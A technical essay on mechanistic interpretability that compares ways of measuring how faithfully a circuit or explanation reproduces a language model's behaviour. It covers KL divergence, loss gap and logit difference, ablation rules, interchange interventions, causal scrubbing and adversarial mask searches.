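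A coefficient for the whole network gives little information about any one circuit. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) compute a coefficient for one attention head by varying its weights and holding all others fixed. In a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks, second-layer heads that run simple algorithms, such as matching brackets or continuing a repeated sequence, had lower coefficients than heads that memorize common combinations of tokens. They can also compute the coefficient from the loss on a narrower set of texts. Two heads that continue repeated sequences had almost identical coefficients on general text, but one had a much higher coefficient on computer code. Removing that head mainly hurt predictions involving punctuation and special characters, which is consistent with its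 higher coefficient on code.

The method assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is hard to verify. Wang and colleagues trust the ordering of their estimates more than the values. With better estimates, the same approach could replace the fixed $b$ bits per weight in the subset code. One would vary only the circuit's weights, measure the loss on the prompts that define the behavior, and add $\lambda$ bits each time the tolerance halves. The starting number of bits would still depend on the parametrization.

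## Measuring how far a circuit's outputs depart from the model's

Researchers plot several different quantities on the loss axis of a size-loss curve, and changing the quantity can reverse the ranking of two circuits. The loss axis therefore needs a careful definition, even though it looks easier to define than the size axis because cross-entropy and KL divergence already have units.

Much of the evidence comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI), where a model must complete a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom handed the keys to" with "Anna". Papers on this task often report the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the model's logit difference averages about 3.5, a difference at which the right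 name is about 33 times as likely as the wrong one.

| Measure | Unit | Zero when | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss | nats | The circuit is certain of every right answer | The model |
| Loss gap | nats | Circuit and model have the same average loss | Errors that cancel between prompts |
| KL divergence | nats | Their predictions match on every prompt | Whether the predictions are right |
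| Change in average logit difference | nats (log-odds) | Both prefer the right answer equally on average | All other tokens, and errors that cancel |
| Top-choice disagreement | share of prompts | Both have the same most likely token on every prompt | How likely that token is |

In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) use "hard" faithfulness to mean agreement between the circuit and the model on the top token, and "soft" faithfulness to mean the circuit's task score divided by the model's. They consider hard faithfulness closer to actual behavior, although soft faithfulness is more common.

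### A perfect score for a circuit that disagrees

Task loss, which Gao and colleagues use for their curves, doesn't compare the circuit's outputs with the model's, so a circuit can score better than the model just by leaving out a part that makes the right answer less likely. Subtracting the model's loss gives the loss gap, which is zero when the outputs are identical but can also be zero when they differ.

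Suppose there are two equally common inputs, each with two possible answers. The model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on the first input and 0.6 on the second, and the circuit gives it 0.6 and 0.9. Both have an average loss of 0.31 nats, so the loss gap is zero. The KL divergence is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4}\approx0.23,\qquad 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1}\approx0.31,$$

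for a mean of about 0.27 nats. The circuit is confident where the model is unsure and unsure where the model is confident. The average logit difference misses this too, since it is 1.30 for both. So does top-choice agreement, because both prefer the right answer on both inputs.

If we instead calculate the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the model's on each prompt, we get 18% and 542%, which average to 280%. A single prompt on which the model's logit difference is small can dominate such an average. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found the same problem in the published IOI circuit for GPT-2 Small. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores than averaging the logit differences first, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

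Real circuits with the same accuracy can also differ widely in how far their outputs depart from the model's. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) retrained language models so that a behavior would run through fewer edges. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the retrained circuit had a KL divergence of 0.056 from the original model, while a circuit from the unmodified network, chosen to have the same accuracy, had a divergence of 0.50. The retrained circuit was expected to do better because the retraining minimized this same divergence, but comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the ninefold difference. Senthil Kumar trained on the model's predictions instead of the right answers because training on the right answers would let the network relearn the task through the remaining connections.

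In a version of the same experiments with a coarser graph, KL divergence and logit difference ranked circuits in opposite orders. A 13-edge IOI circuit in GPT-2 had a divergence of 0.079 from the original model but recovered only 58% of the logit difference (counting a fully ablated network as 0%). A 15-edge circuit in the larger Llama-3.2-1B recovered 95% but had a higher divergence, 0.217. One possible reason is that a circuit can lose much of a large logit difference with little effect on its predictions. With two possible answers, a fall in logit difference from 6 to 3.5 lowers the probability of the right answer from 99.8% to 97%, a divergence of only 0.02 nats.

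*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends computing several measures and describes logit difference as the most trustworthy when the measures disagree. It says to expect less disagreement when the question is only whether a proposed circuit is the right one. That may often be true, but the example with two inputs shows that three of the measures can agree and all miss the difference.

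### When the loss gap equals the KL divergence

The loss gap and the KL divergence are equal if the labels come from the model itself. For a prompt $x$, let $p$ be the model's predictions, $q$ the circuit's, and $t$ the distribution that produces the labels. The loss gap on this prompt is

$$\sum_y t(y)\,[-\log q(y)]-\sum_y t(y)\,[-\log p(y)]=\sum_y t(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

If the model generates the labels, then $t=p$ and the right-hand side is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ by definition. The expected loss gap averaged over prompts therefore equals the average KL divergence. In the example above, labels sampled from the model would be wrong 10% of the time on the first input and 40% on the second, and the expected loss gap would be 0.27 instead of zero.

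For any other labels, adding and subtracting $\sum_y t(y)\log t(y)$ turns the loss gap into

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(t\,\|\,q)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(t\,\|\,p).$$

This measure compares the circuit's distance from the truth with the model's, and it is negative whenever the circuit is closer. Good calibration doesn't prevent this, because it makes the model's probabilities right on average over groups of prompts, but the proof holds only if they are right on each prompt.

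We rarely need to sample the labels, because the model provides its whole distribution and we can compute the sum directly. The result matters mainly for interpreting published numbers. For example, when Bushnaq and colleagues ran their model with only the subcomponents it needed, its loss on real text rose by 0.23 nats, but the KL divergence could be larger or smaller than that.

### Direction, averages and tails

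KL divergence isn't symmetric. If the model's distribution $p$ is evenly split between two tokens and the circuit's distribution $q$ gives them 0.99 and 0.01, then $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ is 1.61 nats, while $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$ is 0.64. Putting the model first heavily penalizes a circuit that nearly rules out a token the model often produces, while the reverse order heavily penalizes a circuit that often produces a token the model nearly rules out. Conmy and colleagues and Senthil Kumar both put the model first. In that order, the divergence is also the expected extra code length from encoding the model's outputs with a code based on the circuit's distribution.

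A divergence is hard to interpret on its own, but Pinsker's inequality limits how much the predictions can differ. If the divergence is $D$ nats, the probabilities that the circuit and the model assign to any set of tokens differ by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, so a divergence of 0.02 allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points. The median divergence in Senthil Kumar's main experiments was 0.215, which allows an average difference of up to 33 points. The circuits still chose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of examples.

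The mean KL divergence also limits how common large errors can be, because KL divergence is never negative. If the mean is 0.01 nats, at most 1% of prompts can have a divergence above 1 nat, though the mean doesn't limit how large the divergence is on those prompts. A mean logit difference doesn't limit how common large errors are, because a score of 200% on one prompt can offset a score of zero on another. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that the IOI circuit matched the model reasonably well on average but not on many individual prompts, and recommends reporting the worst case too. A high percentile of the KL divergence would be a reasonable compromise, because the worst case depends heavily on how many prompts the researchers tried.

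### Which tokens should count

Conmy and colleagues tried several measures in ACDC, their edge-deleting algorithm, and found KL divergence over the whole vocabulary the least flawed. It doesn't require a list of right and wrong answers, and a circuit can't improve its score by outperforming the model. When an early version of ACDC maximized logit difference on IOI, the logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run, compared with 3.55 for the published circuit. Trying to match the model's logit difference was also unstable, because the algorithm deleted different edges depending on whether the current circuit was above or below the target. KL divergence worked fairly well on every task except completing Python documentation.

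Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, measure a circuit's task accuracy and also report a KL divergence over only the possible answers. They argue against comparing outputs over the full vocabulary because a circuit has to perform only one task and shouldn't lose points for differences in unrelated abilities. They also object to raw logit differences, which outliers can distort and which don't reflect how people use language models.

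We can separate what the two sides disagree about. Let $A$ be the set of candidate answers, and let $p_A$ be the model's probabilities after rescaling them to sum to 1 within $A$. Write $\bar A$ for all the other tokens. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=D_{\text{in/out}}+p(A)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_A\,\|\,q_A)+p(\bar A)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\bar A}\,\|\,q_{\bar A}).$$

Here $D_{\text{in/out}}$ is the divergence over whether the next token is a candidate. The second term is the divergence over which candidate it is, and the third covers everything else.

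Suppose the model gives "Anna" a probability of 0.6, "Tom" 0.1 and all other tokens combined 0.3, while the circuit gives them 0.3, 0.05 and 0.65. "Anna" is six times as likely as "Tom" in both, so the logit difference is unchanged and the second term is zero. The third term is also zero if the other tokens keep their relative probabilities. The first term is 0.25 nats, because the two names have a combined probability of 0.7 in the model but only 0.35 in the circuit.

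Yu and colleagues' objection is convincing for the third term, which for IOI would include the circuit's preference between "the" and "his", but less so for the first. Knowing that the sentence needs a name is part of the behavior if the behavior is defined as "complete the sentence with the right name", but not if it is defined as "choose between two names". Accuracy also discards more than the objection requires, since the second term ignores the other tokens but still detects a change from 0.9 to 0.6, which accuracy misses. All three terms are in nats, so a paper could report them separately.

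### Scores relative to an empty circuit

Many papers rescale their measure so that the full model scores 1 and an empty circuit, with everything ablated, scores 0. *MIB*, the benchmark for interpretability methods, defines

$$f=\frac{m(\mathcal C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $\mathcal C$ the circuit, $\mathcal N$ the full network and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same formula with mean ablation. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, rescales the KL divergence instead, with $f=1-\mathrm{KL}/\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}$, where $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}$ is the divergence after cutting every edge.

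These scores depend on $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}$, the divergence of the empty circuit. A circuit with a divergence of 0.3 nats scores 0.95 if $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}$ is 6 nats, but 0.80 if it is 1.5. With resampling, the empty circuit is the model running on the partner prompt, so $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}$ is the divergence between the model's predictions on the two prompts. Choosing a partner prompt that changes the predictions more can therefore raise every circuit's score.

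The effect on logit differences can be even larger. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3.5 and the partner prompt reverses the answer, so the empty circuit's logit difference is −3.5. A circuit that doesn't distinguish between the names has a logit difference of 0 and scores 0.5. If mean ablation instead gives the empty circuit a logit difference of 0, the same circuit scores 0.

The highest attainable score can also differ between tasks. Khadka trained a program to prune circuits from the 3,000 highest-ranked of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,000 edges. Keeping all 3,000 edges gave scores between 0.85 and 0.92 on variants of the Python documentation task, but 1.00 on choosing "he" or "she". Khadka therefore set a separate target for each task.

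*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* explains that *MIB*'s two summary scores suit different goals. The area under the curve of $f$, which keeps increasing even when a circuit outperforms the model, suits finding the parts that help with a task. The area between the curve and $f=1$ suits explaining the whole algorithm, including unwanted behavior.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to the second area because a method that identifies parts with a strong negative effect will add them to the circuit early, which lowers $f$ and makes the method look worse. This penalty is correct if the area is supposed to measure distance, since a small circuit full of such parts does behave unlike the model. But the area is a poor measure of whether a method found the important parts.

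### Pretraining compute recovered

A loss gap of 0.1 nats is hard to interpret without knowing how much training it takes to improve by that much. "Pretraining compute recovered" converts the gap into a share of the model's training. It is the percentage of training compute that the original model had used when its loss was equal to the loss of the explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues report it for their 67-million-parameter model, whose final loss was 2.71:

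| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded ones scaled down at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with any estimated importance | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Progress slows late in training, so the scale is very sensitive near the top. The first 0.01 nats of added loss lowers the score by 18 percentage points, and the next 0.12 lowers it by another 55. The 82% figure also uses every subcomponent, so it mostly shows that the parts nearly add up to the original weights. It doesn't show that a few of them are enough on a given input.

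Comparing this percentage between models assumes that both used their training compute about equally well, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out. Suppose one model trained for so long that it was within 0.1 nats of its final loss after 10% of its run, while another took 40%. An explanation that adds 0.1 nats would score 10% on the first model and 40% on the second. For comparison, they cite an earlier result of 10% for replacing one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features. Their own result of 8% to 27% covers nearly all the weight matrices of their model, but the models differ so much in size and training that the percentages are weak evidence about which method is better.

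The learning rate may also bias the measure, because it usually falls toward the end of training, which lowers the loss. A shorter run with its own complete schedule would reach a loss of 2.84 with less compute than the original run had used at that point, so the explanation would score lower against the shorter run. The measure also can't detect errors that cancel, because it is a rescaled task loss. An explanation can have the same loss as an earlier version of the model without making the same predictions.

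### The ablation rule

All of these measures require choosing what replaces the nodes or edges outside the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* tested how much this choice matters. The researchers who found the IOI circuit had ablated whole nodes, replaced them with means, and specified which positions in the sentence to leave intact. They reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Ablating edges instead of nodes, while still specifying positions, raised the median well above 100%. Resampling gave lower scores than using means, and ablating at every position also lowered the scores. Computing the means over more prompts raised them. Some combinations gave results below 0%, and any of these could have led the original researchers to a different circuit.

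The paper also shows why there may be no correct choice of ablation, using a tiny transformer with a known program. The program calculates what proportion of the preceding characters are "x", and one of its edges carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling leaves this information intact and the circuit doesn't need the edge. Zero ablation removes the information, so the circuit needs the edge when that method is used. ACDC seemed to fail on such networks when it used resampling because Conmy and colleagues compared its output with the circuit that zero ablation requires. In the paper's own tests, ACDC and two older methods all perfectly recovered the circuit that resampling requires.

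For IOI, the same choice determines whether the circuit has to compute that a name comes next. It does under zero ablation, but not under mean ablation over similar sentences, because those means preserve that information throughout the network. The first term in the breakdown of the KL divergence above concerns the same information, so the disputes over vocabulary and ablation partly overlap.

Yu and colleagues prefer zero ablation because it is the strictest test. The circuit that ACDC found for IOI was right 51.6% of the time under zero ablation, barely better than guessing. They argue that resampling leaves too much of the original information in place, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between original and resampled activations on IOI. But we should expect high similarity between two sentences that differ by one name, and the small remaining difference may be what the task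 depends on. The low accuracy shows that the circuit can't work alone, but it may still choose between names correctly when the rest of the sentence's information is available. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adds that zero is an arbitrary value for an activation, so there is no reason to assume it is neutral.

Strict tests can also overrate a circuit. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found that the attention heads one method selected in a Llama model kept most of the accuracy when the other heads were zero-ablated, although removing the selected heads from the full model did relatively little damage. Its explanation is that zeroing the other heads can remove interference.

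Later work has found that other details of how a circuit is tested can also have large effects. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of testing a circuit defined by its edges. One keeps only those edges, and the other keeps every outgoing edge of any node that has at least one edge in the circuit. On a copying task in five models, accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher with the second method. A size-loss curve that used the second method but counted only the circuit's own edges would pair the size of one circuit with the loss of a much larger one.

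Results also depend on whether the search and the test use the same rule. *MIB* tests every circuit by resampling, and one method's distance from GPT-2 Small on IOI was 0.03 when the search also used resampling but 0.29 when it used means. Senthil Kumar found circuits by resampling and then tested some of them with means. Two of the circuits for completing Python documentation, with 64 and 512 edges, fell to zero accuracy, while another with 512 edges was still 92% accurate.

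Some results are less sensitive to the ablation rule. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the rule. The paper's own ranking, which accounts for combinations of heads, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 under four rules. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) also reports its effects under several replacement rules rather than assuming that the circuit is independent of them.

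The ablation rule is therefore part of the distortion measure. For KL divergence, the full definition is

$$d(\mathcal C)=\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{r}\,\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q_{\mathcal C}(\cdot\mid x,r)\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $r$ stands for the replacement values that the rule supplies. Even the order of the averages matters when $r$ is random. Suppose the model gives an answer a probability of 0.7, and the circuit gives it 0.9 with one replacement and 0.5 with another. Averaging the circuit's predictions first gives a divergence of zero, while averaging the two divergences gives 0.12 nats. Two curves that use different rules for $r$ plot different quantities, even if both papers label the axis "KL divergence".

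## Measuring agreement under intervention

A circuit can match a network's outputs on every prompt but compute them differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore distinguish behavioral faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs, from mechanistic faithfulness, which they call explanatory. The latter also requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the model's activations layer by layer. A network can contain values that track a variable without using them, so looking at activations is not enough to check this. Researchers therefore change an internal value and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

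### Two explanations that agree on every input

Suppose a network takes four bits and outputs whether the number of ones is even. The bits can be written as a square, with $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom row. The row explanation is that the network checks whether $a=b$, checks whether $c=d$, and outputs yes if the two checks give the same result. The column explanation is that it does the same with $a=c$ and $b=d$. Both explanations give the right answer on all 16 inputs. They are also equally long, because they differ only in wiring, so no curve of explanation size against output error can distinguish them.

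An interchange intervention can distinguish the row explanation from the column explanation. It runs the network on a base input but replaces one internal value with the value from a run on a source input. Suppose the network works by rows, and a neuron $h$ is 1 when $a=b$ and 0 otherwise. Take 0000 as the base and 0100 as the source. On the source, $a$ and $b$ differ, so $h$ is 0. When we copy this 0 into the base run, the network compares it with the 1 from $c=d$ and answers no, as the row explanation predicts. If $h$ stood for $a=c$ instead, it would be 1 on both inputs, so the column explanation predicts that the answer stays yes.

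Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of such interventions on which the network and the explanation give the same output:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\mathbb E_{b,s}\Bigl[\mathbf 1\bigl\{N(b;\,h\leftarrow h(s))=A(b;\,u\leftarrow u(s))\bigr\}\Bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the network, $A$ is the explanation written as an algorithm, $u$ is the variable that $h$ supposedly holds, and $b$ and $s$ are the base and source. Over all 256 pairs of inputs, the row explanation scores 100% and the column explanation 50%, which is chance. Sending the 256 intervened outputs takes no extra bits with the row explanation and 256 extra bits with the column explanation.

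If the source is always the same as the base, the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy. Letting them differ adds many tests. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand for a similar task with three shapes instead of bits. It has 81 possible inputs, but there are 531,441 ways to choose a base and a separate source for each of its two internal variables. Their algorithm matches the network on all of them.

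### Causal abstraction

The general framework behind this test is causal abstraction. An alignment assigns a group of neurons to each variable in the algorithm, with a rule for translating the neurons' values into the variable's. Let $\tau$ translate a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and let $\omega$ translate interventions in the same way. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if

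$$\tau(N_i)=A_{\omega(i)}$$

for every intervention $i$ in a chosen set, where $N_i$ and $A_{\omega(i)}$ are the states that result. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same state as translating and then intervening on the algorithm. The alignment is an essential part of the claim. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable.

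Trained networks rarely satisfy this equation exactly, so Geiger and colleagues also define an approximate version, which requires a distance between the two sides, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the mean or the maximum. Interchange intervention accuracy uses the mean and checks only whether the outputs match. KL divergence can also serve as the distance, so the distortion axis of a size-loss curve can include interventions without changing its unit. The distribution over interventions then becomes part of the definition of distortion, just as the ablation rule did.

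### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions usually change something that should matter. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) instead makes every replacement that should not matter if a hypothesis is true, all in one run, and checks whether the network still performs well.

Suppose a network reads three numbers. Under the hypothesis, unit A computes whether the first number is above 3, unit B computes whether the second is, and unit D computes whether either is, while unit C is irrelevant. The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's value on one should work equally well on the other. C's value can come from any input. The algorithm starts at the output and works backward. For a unit that matters, it picks a random input on which the hypothesized variable has the same value, then repeats the procedure for whatever feeds into that unit. For an irrelevant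 unit, it picks at random from all inputs. In one of Redwood's tests, a single run combined up to 51 inputs.

The score is 100% if the loss doesn't change and 0% if the loss rises to the level that randomly shuffled labels would give. For a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, a hypothesis about three attention heads scored 88% with a detailed account of two of them, 84% with a detailed account of only the third, and 72% with detailed accounts of all three. For heads that continue repeated sequences, the usual account scored 35%. Revising it to let the heads compare three tokens instead of one and to include other pathways raised the score to 86%.

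The parentheses results show why these scores can't be plotted directly on a size-loss curve. A longer, more specific hypothesis scored lower because each additional claim allows more replacements. The hypothesis that the network computes its output from its input in a single step allows no replacements and scores 100%. To avoid favoring it, we have to count the function inside each step toward the explanation's length, and here that function is the whole network.

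A high score can also be misleading. If a hypothesis omits a head that suppresses the right answer, scrubbing scrambles that head and may improve performance. The method also can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that the negative results led the group to give up interpretability research, and that he thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy models.

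### When the map can be anything

In the parity example, a single neuron held the variable. Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers first apply an invertible map $\phi$ to the activations. They swap some of the resulting coordinates between base and source, apply $\phi^{-1}$, and let the network finish running. The standard method, distributed alignment search, uses a rotation for $\phi$ and trains it to make the network agree with the algorithm. But the definition doesn't require a rotation. *Parasite Features* (2026), for instance, defines $\phi$ as a learned bijection, which is another term for an invertible map.

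*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that the test cannot distinguish between algorithms for the same task if $\phi$ can be any such function. The theorem assumes that the set of inputs is countable, that the network solves the task, and that its units can be matched, in order, to the algorithm's variables. It also assumes that every hidden layer preserves all information about the input and can lead to any output. Under these conditions, for every algorithm that solves the task, there is a $\phi$ that gives perfect agreement with the network under interchange interventions.

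The column explanation shows how this can happen. Suppose the parity network's hidden layer has real-valued neurons and retains the four input bits. The map can compute whether $a=c$, store the answer in one coordinate, and record the whole input in the others. Swapping the first coordinate can create a combination that no real input produces, such as "the input is 0000, but $a$ and $c$ differ". The inverse map can send this combination to any unused hidden vector, including one from which the network gives the answer the column explanation predicts. The explanation then scores 100%, even though the network never compares $a$ with $c$.

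Sutter and colleagues found that gradient descent can learn such maps. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, it reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained, randomly initialized models of every size.

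Simpler maps were enough as training went on. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect agreement throughout training, whereas one- and two-layer maps reached it only later. A linear map did so only in the fully trained model, and its score roughly followed the model's accuracy. This is some evidence that training produced a variable that is simple to read, though Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally. When they trained and tested the nonlinear map on different sets of names, agreement was low, so the map had partly memorized names.

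### The length of the map

The map can perform the computation attributed to the algorithm, so the explanation's length should include the map's length. If the receiver already has the network, specifying one neuron in a layer of 768 takes about 10 bits. Specifying one direction in that layer takes 767 numbers, or about 6,100 bits at 8 bits each. A nonlinear map with several layers takes far more. Two explanations with the same algorithm can therefore differ in length by a factor of hundreds or more because of their maps alone.

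No published method appears to add the map's length to a score for agreement under interchange. The map would belong in the translation term of Gauderis and colleagues' compositional description length, but they don't measure that term. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers faced the same problem with probes (classifiers trained to read a variable from activations) and never settled it. Some checked how well a probe could memorize arbitrary labels, others plotted accuracy against complexity, and Voita and Titov measured the probe's description length. Researchers have since applied the memorization check to causal abstraction.

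A prequential code could measure a map's length, using the outputs under intervention as data. Each new name would require extra bits if the map only memorized names, but soon almost none if it captured a real variable.

Kolmogorov complexity would be a poor measure of a map's length. Given the network, a short program could recover the input from a hidden vector by trying every input. It could then run any algorithm we like and search for a hidden vector that leads to the desired output. On a finite set of tests, this program may well be shorter than the 6,100 bits for a genuine direction. Counting the parameters of maps with a fixed form, or limiting computation, would exclude such programs.

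### Redundant paths

Interventions also matter when a network has two ways of doing the same thing. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats a circuit as a combination of AND, OR and ADDER gates. Suppose two units, each with the value 1 on a clean prompt and 0 on a corrupted one, feed a third. Noising corrupts one of the two units in the clean run, while denoising restores one in the corrupted run.

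| Gate | Clean run | Clean run, one unit corrupted | Corrupted run | Corrupted run, one unit restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In an OR gate, corrupting either unit alone has no effect, so both look unimportant under noising. Restoring either one changes the output, so both look important under denoising. An AND gate reverses these results, and an ADDER gate gives the same result under both methods.

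Most circuit searches use noising. A greedy search such as ACDC can then delete one branch of an OR gate without reducing faithfulness, but it has to keep the other. The order in which it tests the branches determines which one it keeps. Methods that use gradients to estimate each edge's importance separately can miss both branches. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest circuit with the best faithfulness contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge of each OR gate. A network with ten two-branch OR gates therefore has 1,024 equally small and equally faithful circuits.

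Adding the missing branches to an incomplete circuit makes it longer without reducing the loss, so the incomplete circuit scores better on a size-loss curve. Intervening on the full network reveals the omission. A circuit with only the left branch predicts that corrupting that branch will change the output, but in the full network the right branch keeps the output the same. If the distortion includes such interventions, adding the right branch to the circuit lowers it.

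Chen and colleagues run both kinds of search and compare the results. They classify edges that only noising finds as AND, edges that only denoising finds as OR, and edges that both find as ADDER. In language models, the OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while the AND gates often joined paths for different functions that were both necessary. Some ADDER edges end up in the wrong group if the two searches aren't equally strict.

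Ablation can also disturb the parts it leaves in place, because their inputs change. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits found by four search methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better KL divergence matched the model's answer less often on new prompts. Some disagreement is expected, because a small change in probability can flip an answer and a large one can leave it unchanged. They measured both scores under resampling, so neither shows how the circuit operates in the intact network. When they restored selected signals from the intact network, 96 of the 100 persistent disagreements they had chosen to test disappeared, which suggests that the altered inputs were partly responsible.

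### Average and worst-case ablation

Removing everything outside a circuit at once tests only one of many possible ablations. Bushnaq and colleagues consider a whole range of them in their method, adversarial parameter decomposition. The network that predicts which subcomponents are needed gives each one an importance $g$ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

$$m=g+(1-g)\,r,\qquad 0\le r\le 1.$$

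A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays fully on. One with importance 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1, depending on $r$. Let $D(r)$ be the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the masked model, where $r$ now stands for the choices for all subcomponents together. We can summarize it in several ways:

$$D(0),\qquad \mathbb E_r[D(r)],\qquad \max_r D(r).$$

Distortion can be measured with every unneeded subcomponent removed, as an average over random masks, or as the worst case over masks. Suppose two supposedly unneeded subcomponents add 3 and −3 to a logit. Removing both changes nothing. Independent random masks, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shift the logit by 1 on average in absolute value. Removing only one shifts it by 3, so the two are not actually unneeded, but the ordinary test of removing both would not detect this.

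Partial ablations matter because Bushnaq and colleagues want to combine explanations of single prompts into an explanation of the whole model. If one set of subcomponents explains one prompt and another set explains a second, the model should still handle both prompts when both sets are on. For either prompt, this means turning some unneeded subcomponents back on.

Nobody can test every mask, so the training loss includes both an average term and an adversarial term. The average term uses random values of $r$. For the adversarial term, an optimizer adjusts $r$ by gradient ascent to make the divergence as large as possible, with three updates per batch. In the final evaluation, the search started afresh on a batch of 128 texts, each 512 tokens long:

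| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If these figures are in nats, guessing evenly among the model's 50,277 possible tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the masked model is far worse than an even guess, even though the search could weaken only supposedly unneeded parts. Random masks raised the loss on real text by just 0.13 nats.

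Even 40.2 is only a lower bound on the worst case, because a longer or better search might find more damaging masks (formal proofs can give an upper bound). A worst-case figure is therefore hard to interpret without the number of search steps. The figure also depends on how finely the method divides the weights. Two separate subcomponents have two independent masks, whereas a merged pair has one, so a finer decomposition gives the search more ways to do damage.

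### How much robustness to require

Bushnaq and colleagues think that complete robustness would be too strict, because it could exclude explanations that most people would accept. A network in superposition can contain more circuits than neurons, with only a few in use at a time. The inactive ones still add a little noise. Suppose 1,000 of them each add 0.01 or −0.01 to some value at random. The contributions mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of about 0.3. But if a search removes only the negative contributions, the total is about 5. The output could then change a great deal, even though the network wasn't really using any of these circuits.

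To limit this, the evaluation uses the same value of $r$ for a given subcomponent across the whole batch. The noise differs from text to text, so a shared mask can't exploit all of it. The divergence was 40.2 even with this restriction, so it is hard to attribute entirely to noise tuned to individual prompts. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a much more robust decomposition is possible.

They have no fully satisfying rule for how much robustness is enough, and suggest basing the requirement on the ablations people would actually make. For example, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the subcomponents that matter only in biological contexts, and would need the rest of the model's behavior to stay the same. The mask for this edit is very unlikely to match the noise on unrelated prompts, and a match on one of them would damage only that prompt, whereas a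 systematic flaw in the decomposition could affect many unrelated prompts.

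## Proof length against guaranteed accuracy

An adversarial search over masks gives only a lower bound on the worst case, but a mathematical proof can give an upper bound. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such proofs to plot a curve, measuring length as the number of arithmetic operations needed to check a proof and fidelity as the accuracy it guarantees.

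### The networks and the theorem

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer with a single attention head, no MLP block, and a 32-dimensional residual stream. There are only $64^4$ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so they could also measure the true accuracy, which averages 99.92%.

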